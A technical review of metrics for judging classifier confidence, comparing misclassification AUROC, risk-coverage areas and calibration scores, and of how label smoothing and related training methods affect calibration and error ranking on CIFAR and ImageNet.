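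Researchers can choose the temperature T to improve the ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) fits T on held-out images by minimising an error-detection metric instead of NLL. Changing T does not affect the ranking from scores that use the logits directly, such as the largest logit or the gap between the two largest.

Histogram binning affects the ranking by creating ties. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that binning lowers AUROC and attributes the loss to the small number of distinct confidences it leaves. The loss could be severe on CIFAR-10, where a typical network puts about 93% of images in the highest of 15 equal-width bins. After binning, the errors in that bin have the same confidence as the right answers.

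### Comparing models that make different errors

Ashukha and colleagues object to using misclassification AUROC to compare models. Each model makes different mistakes, so each AUROC is computed on a different detection problem, and the problems can differ in difficulty.

Suppose model X classifies 100 images and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the errors have lower confidence than all 80 right answers. The other ten have the median confidence of the right answers, with 40 right answers above them and 40 below. The first ten errors rank below the right answer in all 800 of their pairs, and the other ten do so in 400 of their 800, so the AUROC is 1,200 / 1,600 = 0.75.

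Model Y gives every image the same confidence as X but correctly classifies X's ten easy errors. Y has 90 right answers, and each of its ten remaining errors has 40 right answers ranked above it and 50 below. Its AUROC is 40 / 90 = 0.44, worse than random, although Y differs from X only in making fewer mistakes.

Y is at least as good as X for any amount of human review. With no review, X makes 20 errors and Y makes ten. If a person checks the ten least confident answers, both models have ten errors left among the other 90.

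Galil and colleagues defend AUROC for comparing models because it is less tied to accuracy than other metrics. They describe two classifiers that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. One has 95% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.95. The other has 40% accuracy, but its confidence is 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong, so an investor who ignores the predictions at 0.4 never loses. AUROC reflects this advantage, while NLL, the Brier score and ECE do not.

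AUROC is a valid measure of how well a network separates its own errors from its right answers, but it can fall when a network becomes more accurate, as in the example of models X and Y. AUROC for misclassification detection therefore cannot rank networks by usefulness unless they make the same predictions.

The objection does not apply when researchers compare several scores for one fixed classifier, because the errors are then identical. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compares four scores for one ImageNet network: the largest probability, the entropy, the gap between the two largest logits, and the energy score, a sum over all logits. The test images can still affect the comparison. On artificially corrupted images, the network's error rate ranges from 24.7% for slight brightness changes to 93.0% for strong impulse noise. If researchers pool all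 corruptions, a score can have a high AUROC partly because it separates noisy images from bright ones, even if it cannot find the errors within either group.

### Out-of-distribution detection

AUROC also measures out-of-distribution detection, which uses a score such as confidence to distinguish test images from images in a different dataset. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the positive cases might be the CIFAR-10 test images and the negative cases photographs of house numbers. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the network is more confident on a random CIFAR-10 test image than on a random house-number photograph 90% of the time.

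Ashukha and colleagues point out that their objection does not apply to this use. A house number is a negative case whatever the model predicts, so the test uses the same images and labels for all models. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to fool a particular model, are an exception because each model usually gets its own set.

AUC can also rank predictions by a score other than confidence. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) separates two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble. The entropy of the averaged probabilities measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. If two networks both give cat and dog 0.5 each, the mutual information is 0. If one gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the averaged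 probabilities are still 0.5 each, but the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69. Such disagreement should be more common on unfamiliar images than on ambiguous images of cats and dogs.

The result depends heavily on which foreign images are used. Ray trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over three sets: house numbers, random noise, and about 5,000 images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes unlike any in CIFAR-10. Random noise looks like nothing in CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 photographs have much in common with the training images, so the average can hide a weakness on one set.

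Ray's own detector reached an average AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.883 for a deep ensemble and 0.897 for a method based on distances to the nearest training images. But the final stage of the detector had trained on 5,000 house-number images, and the test used other images from the same dataset. The deep ensemble had no such examples, so the gap does not show how the two would compare on an unfamiliar kind of image. In the same paper, adding a training term that pulls images of one class closer together raised accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937, so better classification does not always mean better out-of-distribution detection.

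With confidence as the score, out-of-distribution AUROC can also penalise a model for justified doubt. A CIFAR-10 image so blurry that people disagree about it should get low confidence, but the metric treats it as a positive case that should rank above every house number. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common foreign images are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of foreign images and 5% of ordinary ones, and one image in 100 is foreign. Among 10,000 images, it flags 90 foreign ones and 495 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

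### Risk-coverage curves

Selective classification lets a classifier decline the images it is least confident about. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on them. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Galil and colleagues show that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has an error rate of about 5% at full coverage and about 0.5% on the most confident 80% of the images.

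The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the whole curve. Sort the n test images from the most to the least confident, and let R_k be the share of errors among the first k. Then

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_n) / n.

A lower AURC is better. If several images have the same confidence, *ShiftGuard* averages R_k over all orders of the tied images. For model A, every R_k is then 0.2, and so is the AURC. For model B, the errors come last, so only R_9 = 1/9 and R_10 = 2/10 differ from zero, and the AURC is 0.031. Ashukha and colleagues describe the same idea as an accuracy-rejection curve, and Sangalli and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of images that go to a human expert. Apart from details of the calculation, the area under either curve equals 1 − AURC.

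AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so it avoids the problem with models X and Y. Its values are 0.086 for X and 0.081 for Y. But a better AURC does not guarantee that a network suits a given purpose. Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC on ImageNet than the Vision Transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. Yet EfficientNet-V2-XL cannot exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds it at every coverage below 50%. Someone who needs 95% accuracy should therefore compare the largest coverage at which each network reaches it.

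Excess AURC (E-AURC) is meant to remove the effect of accuracy from AURC. It subtracts the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors, which for a large test set with error rate e is about e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). Rabanser and Papernot get the same quantity by integrating, over all coverages, the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the accuracy it would have with a perfect ranking. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, deep ensembles reduced it more than any other method tested, including temperature scaling.

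E-AURC has the same defect that Ashukha and colleagues found in AUROC. Subtracting the lowest possible AURC, which is 0.022 for model X and 0.006 for model Y, leaves an excess of 0.064 for X and 0.075 for Y. Y again looks worse because it makes fewer errors and is therefore measured against a lower minimum. Galil and colleagues also found that E-AURC is still sensitive to accuracy.

Like AUROC, AURC with ordinary errors depends on the order of the confidences, not their size. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images of new places, replaces the error rate in the curve with the cross-entropy of each pixel. The loss in performance in new places was 0.136 by the ordinary AURC and 0.315 by the cross-entropy version. The paper concludes that the ordinary AURC misses more than half of the damage, but the ratio of these numbers doesn't support that conclusion because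 cross-entropy and error rate have different scales. The ordinary AURC does, however, miss overconfidence that leaves the order unchanged.

### The weight of a few confident errors

AURC gives a large weight to errors among the most confident answers. An error at position k adds to R_k and every later term, contributing about ln(n/k)/n in total. On 10,000 images, an error at position 5,000 adds 0.00007, while an error at position 1 adds 0.00098, about 14 times as much. The AURC of Zhu and colleagues' Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 is 0.00489, so a single error on the most confident image would account for a fifth of it. That image might have a wrong label, since Northcutt and colleagues found 54 label errors in the test set.

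Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a case on CIFAR-10 where this weight changes the conclusion. They compared a network trained with an option to abstain, scored by that option, with dropout sampling scored by entropy. The abstaining network had higher accuracy and a better AUROC, but dropout sampling had a better AURC. Of the abstaining network's 446 errors, four among its most confident 27% of answers caused sharp peaks in its risk-coverage curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels.

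Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk. Dividing the errors by the number of accepted images gives the risk for an image that the classifier has already accepted. To evaluate a whole system, they divide by all n images instead, which gives the probability that an image is both accepted and wrong. The area under the resulting curve is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). An error at position k now adds about (1 − k/n)/n, so an error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle. With a as the accuracy,

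AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

A lower AUGRC is better. The second term is its value for a perfect ranking, and random scores give half the error rate. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two random images, either both are errors or one is an error and has higher confidence than the other, which is classified correctly. That probability is twice the AUGRC, because two images are both errors with probability (1 − a)², and the second term is half of that.

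The table compares the areas for the four example models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.020 |
| X | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.055 |

AUGRC always improves when accuracy rises at a fixed AUROC, or when AUROC rises at a fixed accuracy. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scoring methods on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best on five of them. The rankings were stable when the team resampled the test images 500 times, so the changes come from the metric, not noise.

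AUGRC trades off accuracy against ranking by weighting every coverage equally, from answering no images to answering all of them. A hospital that will never review more than a tenth of its images does not need most of that range. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant part of the curve in such cases. None of these areas measures calibration, so they complement NLL, the Brier score and ECE but cannot replace them.

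### Calibration methods and error detection

Zhu and colleagues tested whether methods that improve calibration also help detect errors. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, with ordinary cross-entropy and with several training methods known to improve calibration. The table gives their results for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Mixup trains on blends of two images, focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies well, CS-KD makes predictions for images of the same class more alike, and the L1 penalty keeps the logits small. The error rates were calculated from the difference between AURC and E-AURC, and the AUGRC values from Traub and colleagues' formula.

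| Training method | ECE | Error rate | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 6.3% | 90.76% | 9.94 | 7.4 |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 6.8% | 90.70% | 10.70 | 8.3 |
| L1 penalty | not given | 6.4% | 87.19% | 14.21 | 9.7 |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 5.8% | 86.93% | 15.05 | 8.9 |
| CS-KD | not given | 6.6% | 85.89% | 18.02 | 10.8 |

Ordinary training ranked answers best by all three areas, and label smoothing harmed ranking even more than the methods shown. The comparability objection does not change this result, because AURC and AUGRC account for accuracy and are also best for ordinary training. Mixup does better by AUGRC than by AURC because it makes fewer errors but has more of them at high confidence. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training had the highest AUROC for all four networks. The CIFAR-100 results were less uniform, as mixup slightly improved the Wide ResNet's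 AURC, from 0.0520 to 0.0505, but lowered its AUROC.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to these methods lowering the network's confidence on all images, including those it classifies correctly and easily, which erases information about which images are hard. ECE can improve anyway, because the lower average confidence is closer to the accuracy. With mixup, the overall ECE of the 110-layer ResNet fell while the calibration error on its correct answers rose.

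Calibration and ranking can also improve together, as they did for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary training with CRL, a loss that teaches the network to rank images by how often it classified them correctly during training. They also tested their own method, FMFP, which looks for flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. It combines the existing techniques of training against small perturbations of the weights and averaging the weights from several points in training.

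| Training method | ECE | AUROC | NLL | Brier score | Error rate | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.71% | 93.24% | 0.182 | 0.0715 | 4.4% | 3.8 |
| CRL | 0.44% | 94.24% | 0.152 | 0.0741 | 5.0% | 4.0 |
| FMFP | 0.43% | 95.43% | 0.112 | 0.0557 | 3.7% | 2.3 |

With CRL, ECE falls by more than 80%, AUROC rises by one point and NLL improves, but the Brier score gets worse, probably because CRL makes more mistakes. The Brier score is always at least half the error rate, and this minimum rises by about 0.003, slightly more than the score itself does. AUGRC also gets slightly worse, so the better ranking does not quite make up for the extra errors. Judged only by ECE, AUROC and NLL, CRL would look like a clear improvement on this network.

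The one-point gain in AUROC is also uncertain. The sampling error of AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, here the 435 errors, and at an AUROC of 0.93 the standard error can be as large as 1.2 percentage points. The standard deviations Zhu and colleagues report, 0.15 and 0.23 points, cover differences between training runs but not the choice of test images. Both methods were tested on the same images, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise than the 1.2 points suggest. The evidence for FMFP is more convincing because it improves every column and also beat ordinary training on AUROC for the other three networks on both datasets.

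Zhu and colleagues also noticed that AUROC can fall late in training while accuracy still rises, which they call "reliable overfitting". Part of this fall may have the same cause as the difference between models X and Y. If the network learns to classify its easiest errors correctly, the hard ones remain, and AUROC drops even if no confidence gets worse. Plotting AUGRC by epoch would help separate this effect from a real decline in the ranking.

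Ranking also gets worse when the images are corrupted. The Wide ResNet's average AUROC fell from 93.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 83.8% on corrupted ones with ordinary training, and from 95.4% to 87.3% with FMFP. Rabanser and Papernot also found that the stronger the corruption of CIFAR-10 images, the further the network's selective accuracy fell below that of a perfect ranking. A confidence cut-off that lets few errors through on clean test images can therefore let through many more on corrupted ones.

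## Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers a network's confidence by changing the targets it trains on. In ordinary training, the target for an image is its one-hot vector. Label smoothing takes a share α of the probability from the true class and divides it equally among all K classes, including the true one. The target for class k becomes

y_k(1 − α) + α/K,

where y_k is the one-hot entry. With α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.910 on CIFAR-10 and each other class gets 0.010. On CIFAR-100, the true class gets 0.901 and each other class gets 0.001. The network minimises cross-entropy against these targets, and the rest of the training stays the same.

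Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to improve accuracy, not calibration. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that it cut the error of one ImageNet network from 23.1% to 22.8%, and that many later image, speech and translation models used it.

### The target confidence

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. For a CIFAR-10 training image with α = 0.1, the optimal logit for the true class is therefore ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5 higher than each of the others. Smoothing removes the incentive that one-hot targets create for ever larger logits.

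Weight decay lowers the confidence further. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) solves a simplified model that treats the last-layer features as free variables. In the solution, α appears only in a sum with a term that grows with the strength of weight decay, so weight decay acts like extra smoothing.

The target does not depend on the network's accuracy on new images. The table shows what would happen if a network gave every test image the target confidence.

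| Test accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, one-hot targets | Confidence minus accuracy, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, typical of CIFAR-10 | +5 points | −4 points |
| 79%, typical of CIFAR-100 | +21 points | +11 points |

By this rough estimate, smoothing should make CIFAR-10 networks underconfident and CIFAR-100 networks less overconfident. The underconfidence should be worst on easy images. The ResNet-18 that Galil and colleagues describe has an error rate of 0.5% on the 80% of CIFAR-10 test images where it is most confident. A confidence of 0.91 on those images would be 8.5 points too low, and the 0.955 that α = 0.05 gives would still be 4 points too low.

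The smoothed loss is also not strictly proper. For the blurry picture that is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the expected loss with α = 0.1 is lowest when the model predicts 0.64 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes.

### Early results

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and measured ECE with 15 bins. The ECE was 15.0% with one-hot labels and 2.4% with label smoothing at α = 0.05. Temperature scaling the network trained on one-hot labels, with T = 1.9, gave an ECE of 2.1%. They concluded that label smoothing can calibrate a network without temperature scaling.

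These results don't show whether label smoothing or temperature scaling calibrates better, since a perfectly calibrated network with this accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 1.4% by chance. Temperature scaling takes less compute to tune, because trying another α means training the network again and trying another T does not.

The ResNet-56 had an accuracy of about 72% and an ECE of 2.4%, so its average confidence on the test images was at most about 75%, below the target of 95%. The rough estimate therefore overstates the confidence of smoothed networks on CIFAR-100.

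Guo, Ross and colleagues tested α = 0.05 on both datasets, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They trained for 800 epochs without data augmentation and used 20 bins.

| Dataset | Training | ECE | Best temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 5.13% | 1.4 | 1.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed | 3.78% | 0.9 | 1.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 9.89% | 1.3 | 5.56% |
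| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed | 6.73% | 1.1 | 6.52% |

As predicted, the temperatures indicate that the smoothed network was underconfident on CIFAR-10 and slightly overconfident on CIFAR-100. Smoothing lowered the raw ECE on both datasets, but after temperature scaling the ordinary networks were better calibrated than the smoothed ones.

### Tighter clusters and lost information

Müller and colleagues explain the effect of label smoothing through the geometry of the features in the network's last hidden layer. The final layer has one weight vector per class, which acts as a template. The closer an image's features are to a class's template, the larger that class's logit. Training with smoothed targets encourages features that are close to the template of the true class and equally far from all the others.

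To show this, they chose three classes, drew the plane through the three templates and projected the images' features onto it. For airplane, automobile and bird on CIFAR-10, an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) trained on one-hot labels produced broad clusters. With α = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle, although accuracy was almost the same (86.7%, against 86.8% with one-hot labels). A ResNet-56 showed the same pattern for beaver, dolphin and otter on CIFAR-100. On images outside the training set, the tight clusters spread towards the centre of the triangle. This explains how a network can fit a single target confidence in training and still give new images a full range of confidences.

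The clusters tighten because smoothed labels penalize a network for dividing probability unevenly among the wrong classes. If a network gives a cat picture a probability of 0.91 for cat, the loss with one-hot labels is the same however the network divides the other 0.09. With smoothed labels, the loss is 0.16 higher if dog gets 0.082 and the other eight classes get 0.001 each than if all nine get 0.01. The network therefore learns to discard the information that this cat looks a little like a dog.

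Müller and colleagues tested for the lost information with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network trains on the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-56 teacher and an AlexNet student, smoothing made the teacher more accurate up to α = 0.6, but its students were no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. On handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the teacher's error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised its student's error from 0.74% to 0.91%.

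Guo, Ross and colleagues followed a network through training on CIFAR-10 and found that misclassified test images moved closer and closer to the centre of the wrong class's cluster, while the network became more confident in its mistakes. They suggest that label smoothing, which tightens the clusters further, leaves errors of this kind that a single temperature cannot remove.

### The 2026 comparison

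Horowitz and Gal (2026) give the most complete recent figures in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. They propose a training method, NeSCal, which encourages similar images to get similar probabilities, and compare it with label smoothing and other methods. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet on each dataset for 200 epochs with four random seeds. They used validation NLL to select the epoch and to choose between α = 0.05 and α = 0.1. ECE uses 15 equal-width bins, and TS stands for temperature scaling.

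| Network and dataset | Training | Accuracy | NLL | NLL after TS | Brier score | ECE | ECE after TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 93.70% | 0.207 | 0.186 | 0.095 | 2.46% | 0.64% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Smoothed | 94.56% | 0.229 | 0.219 | 0.087 | 3.98% | 1.41% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 95.11% | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.078 | 2.75% | 0.70% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Smoothed | 95.30% | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.075 | 1.64% | 1.19% |
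| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 75.29% | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.345 | 5.90% | 1.61% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Smoothed | 75.18% | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.343 | 1.39% | 2.52% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 76.84% | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.332 | 8.19% | 1.86% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Smoothed | 77.46% | 0.839 | 0.837 | 0.316 | 3.41% | above 1.88% |

The last entry is a lower limit. Horowitz and Gal tried five corrections on every network. The best one for this network was not temperature scaling, and it left an ECE of 1.88%.

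### Expected calibration error

The ResNet-50 results match the prediction. Smoothing raised the ECE on CIFAR-10, where the network is accurate, and cut it by three quarters on CIFAR-100.

The Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 is an exception. Smoothing lowered its ECE from 2.75% to 1.64% even though its accuracy was above 95%, probably because of the smoothing strength. An ECE of 1.64% means that the average confidence was at least 93.7%. This is above the target of 91% for α = 0.1, so the α selected on validation NLL was almost certainly 0.05. With equal-mass bins the smoothed network's ECE is 2.17%, so equal-width bins miss part of its calibration error.

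After temperature scaling, the label-smoothed networks have the higher ECE in all four comparisons. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the difference could be as small as a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the differences for the ResNet-50 are too large to come from noise in the binned estimates alone. The smoothed ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had hardly any overall overconfidence left to correct, and temperature scaling raised its ECE from 1.39% to 2.52% while lowering its NLL by only 0.0015.

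Smoothing helps more when the test images are of lower quality than the training images. Horowitz and Gal also tested the networks on corrupted versions of both datasets, without temperature scaling. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell to about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, and all the networks became severely overconfident. Smoothing lowered ECE and NLL for all four networks. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 15.9% to 13.8%, and for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, from 25.5% to 17.8%. So a network that is underconfident on clean images can be overconfident on corrupted ones.

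### Negative log-likelihood and Brier score

Label smoothing raises the NLL of correctly classified images. When the network predicts the right class with the target confidence, the loss is −ln 0.91 = 0.094 with α = 0.1 and 0.046 with α = 0.05, while an ordinary network's loss on an easy image is close to zero. At 95% accuracy, the extra loss on correctly classified images with α = 0.1 adds about 0.09 to the test NLL, more than half the total of 0.152 for the deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues trained.

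But smoothing reduces the loss on confident mistakes. If a smoothed network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.91 and the true class 0.01, the loss on that image is 4.6, compared with 13.8 for an ordinary network that gives the true class a probability of one in a million. Whether smoothing lowers the NLL therefore depends on how many mistakes a network makes and how confident it is in them. In the table, smoothing raised the raw NLL of the ResNet-50 on both datasets and lowered that of the Wide ResNet on both.

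After temperature scaling, the smoothed networks have higher NLL than the ordinary ones in all four cases. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, scaling lowered the ordinary network's NLL by 0.040 and the smoothed network's by 0.0006. Even with more elaborate corrections, the smoothed networks have higher NLL than the ordinary networks with temperature scaling alone. The best of the five corrections for each smoothed network, chosen by test result, gives an NLL of 0.211 for the ResNet-50 and 0.164 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and 0.894 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. This would be expected if smoothing destroys information about the images instead of only shifting the confidence. Müller and colleagues found the same in machine translation, where a model trained on one-hot targets had a lower NLL than a smoothed one at every temperature they tried.

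The Brier score favours smoothing in all four comparisons. It hardly penalises the target confidence of 0.91, at which a correct image scores 0.009, about a tenth of a typical CIFAR-10 score. Smoothing also raised the accuracy of three of the four networks. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the error rate fell by 0.86 points, which lowers the smallest Brier score possible at that error rate by 0.004, half of the observed improvement of 0.008. The table reports scores before temperature scaling, which would remove the overconfidence of the networks trained without smoothing.

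### Why smoothing harms the ranking of errors

Zhu and colleagues had already found that label smoothing damages error detection on CIFAR-10 more than mixup or CS-KD does. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*.

If a network learned the smoothed probabilities perfectly, label smoothing would not change the order of the images by confidence. The network's confidence in an answer with true probability a would be (1 − α)a + α/K, which rises with a. The harm must therefore come from images on which the network has not learned the right probabilities.

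For those images, Xia and colleagues compare how the two losses change the logits. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − q_k, where p_k is the predicted and q_k the true probability. Smoothing replaces q_k by (1 − α)q_k + α/K, which adds

α(q_k − 1/K)

to the gradient. Training moves a logit against its gradient, so smoothing pushes each logit down in proportion to the true probability of its class. The part α/K is the same for every class and has no effect on the softmax.

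For the predicted class, q_k is the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the model is equally confident on two images, but its answer has a 95% chance of being right on the first and a 40% chance on the second. With α = 0.1, and ignoring a term that is the same for both, smoothing pushes down the largest logit with a force of αq_k, which is 0.095 for the first image and 0.040 for the second. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence more for the answer that is more likely to be right, and the difference grows with α.

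The argument compares two gradients at one moment of training, so it doesn't prove how a trained network will rank its predictions. Xia and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch, varying only α. They used a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a network that labels every pixel of street scenes. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly when the network classified every image, but at lower coverage it produced more errors than ordinary training, and stronger smoothing produced more still. With errors limited to 1% of accepted predictions, the smoothed ImageNet networks could classify almost no images.

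A second test checked the mechanism directly by comparing the top logits of right and wrong answers with the same confidence. The wrong answers had larger top logits in smoothed networks, while the two groups had roughly equal top logits in ordinary networks.

In a third test, Xia and colleagues mixed the 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and kept the most confident 10% of all answers. The networks had not seen the sketches in training.

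| ResNet-50 training | Errors among 9,088 accepted answers | Error rate on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 168 | 6.4% |
| α = 0.1 | 470 | 17.8% |
| α = 0.2 | 774 | 24.1% |
| α = 0.3 | 905 | 27.4% |

The Vision Transformer showed the same trend but less strongly, with 125 errors after ordinary training and 260 with α = 0.1.

On CIFAR-100, Xia and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet and again found that smoothing hurt selective classification, this time without improving accuracy. Horowitz and Gal's results are less clear. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, smoothing left the misclassification AUROC nearly unchanged (0.874 against 0.877) and improved the AURC from 0.0613 to 0.0530. Traub and colleagues' formula gives a smaller improvement in AUGRC, from 0.0487 to 0.0473, so most of the gain in AURC comes from the few most confident answers, which is where Xia and colleagues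 found the harm. Smoothing therefore often hurts selective classification, but not always.

Smoothing has no consistent effect on out-of-distribution detection either. When Horowitz and Gal tested detection with images of house numbers, smoothing lowered the AUROC of the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.936 to 0.859 but raised that of the Wide ResNet from 0.900 to 0.921.

### Repairing the ranking

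Xia and colleagues repair the ranking with logit normalisation, a method from *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. The method subtracts the mean from an image's logits, divides them by their p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p) and uses the largest result as the confidence score. They choose the p that minimises AURC on held-out images.

Two CIFAR-10 images with the same confidence show how this changes the order. Image 1's top logit is 4 above each of the other nine. Image 2's top logit is 1.82 above the second highest and 8 above each of the other eight.

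| | Confidence | Top logit after subtracting the mean | Normalised score, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.858 | 3.6 | 0.95 |
| Image 2 | 0.858 | 6.6 | 0.73 |

Normalisation ranks image 2 lower, which is sensible in a smoothed network because training pushes the logits of all the wrong classes to be equal. An image with one strong rival class departs from this pattern and has a large top logit, which Xia and colleagues found to be a sign of errors.

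In the experiments, normalisation brought networks trained with label smoothing close to those trained on one-hot labels, and it also worked for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. It made little difference to the one-hot networks, whose top logits give no extra information about errors. The normalised score is not a probability, so the method does not change NLL, the Brier score or ECE.

### Margin-based smoothing and focal loss

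Two other training methods aim to prevent overconfidence. The first is margin-based label smoothing, which *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao et al., 2025) describes as penalizing the network only when its top logit exceeds another logit by more than a set margin. On CIFAR-10, a gap of 6 between the top logit and every other logit corresponds to a confidence of 0.978, so a margin of 6 leaves room for higher justified confidence than the gap of 4.5 that ordinary smoothing with α = 0.1 prescribes.

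Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy −ln r of an image by (1 − r)^γ, where r is the probability of the true class. It is not a proper score. For a yes-or-no event with probability 0.9 and γ = 2, reporting a probability of about 0.69 minimizes the expected loss. This pull towards lower confidence counteracts the overconfidence that comes from overfitting.

Horowitz and Gal tuned both methods by validation NLL. The table gives their results for the ResNet-50. The AURC values for ordinary training are derived from the percentage improvements they report for NeSCal.

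| Dataset | Training | ECE | ECE after TS | NLL after TS | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 2.46% | 0.64% | 0.186 | about 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Margin-based | 2.08% | 1.52% | 0.221 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 1.14% | 0.91% | 0.181 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 5.90% | 1.61% | 0.849 | about 69.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Margin-based | 3.84% | 1.94% | 0.856 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 2.73% | 2.08% | 0.845 | 69.3 |

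Margin-based smoothing has the same weaknesses as ordinary smoothing. It lowers the raw ECE, but after temperature scaling it has worse ECE and NLL than one-hot training on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it is much worse at ranking errors.

Focal loss does better, with a slightly lower NLL after temperature scaling than one-hot training on both datasets. For the Wide ResNet, the advantage is clear on CIFAR-100 (0.768 against 0.807) and negligible on CIFAR-10 (0.1568 against 0.1575). Part of the advantage comes from accuracy, which focal loss raised in all four cases. Its ranking of errors is still worse than that of one-hot training on CIFAR-10, in line with the results of Zhu and colleagues for the 110-layer ResNet.

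## Comparing uncertainty methods on CIFAR

Papers that propose an uncertainty method usually compare it with others in a table of accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE. Such a table can mislead because the methods differ in accuracy and in how overconfident they are after training.

Longer training and temperature scaling can bring a single network's NLL close to that of a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet-18 ensemble had an NLL of 0.152, more than a third lower than the 0.237 of their single network. Berta and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 for longer, then temperature-scaled it, and got 0.154. To measure the effect of ensembling alone, researchers have to train the single network and the ensemble the same way and fit a separate temperature to each.

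### The spread between training runs

Retraining a network with a different random seed changes every metric slightly, so a gap between two methods means little unless it exceeds this variation. Ashukha and colleagues measured the variation for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with each method at its best temperature and ten predictions averaged per image. The NLL was 0.125 for a single network and 0.119 for dropout sampling. It was 0.122 for K-FAC Laplace, which draws weights from a Gaussian shaped by the curvature of the loss, and 0.127 for variational inference, which trains a mean and a variance for every weight. The standard deviation between runs was 0.005 for both the single network and K-FAC Laplace, so these four methods are hardly distinguishable by NLL. An ensemble of ten networks had an NLL of 0.095, six standard deviations below the single network.

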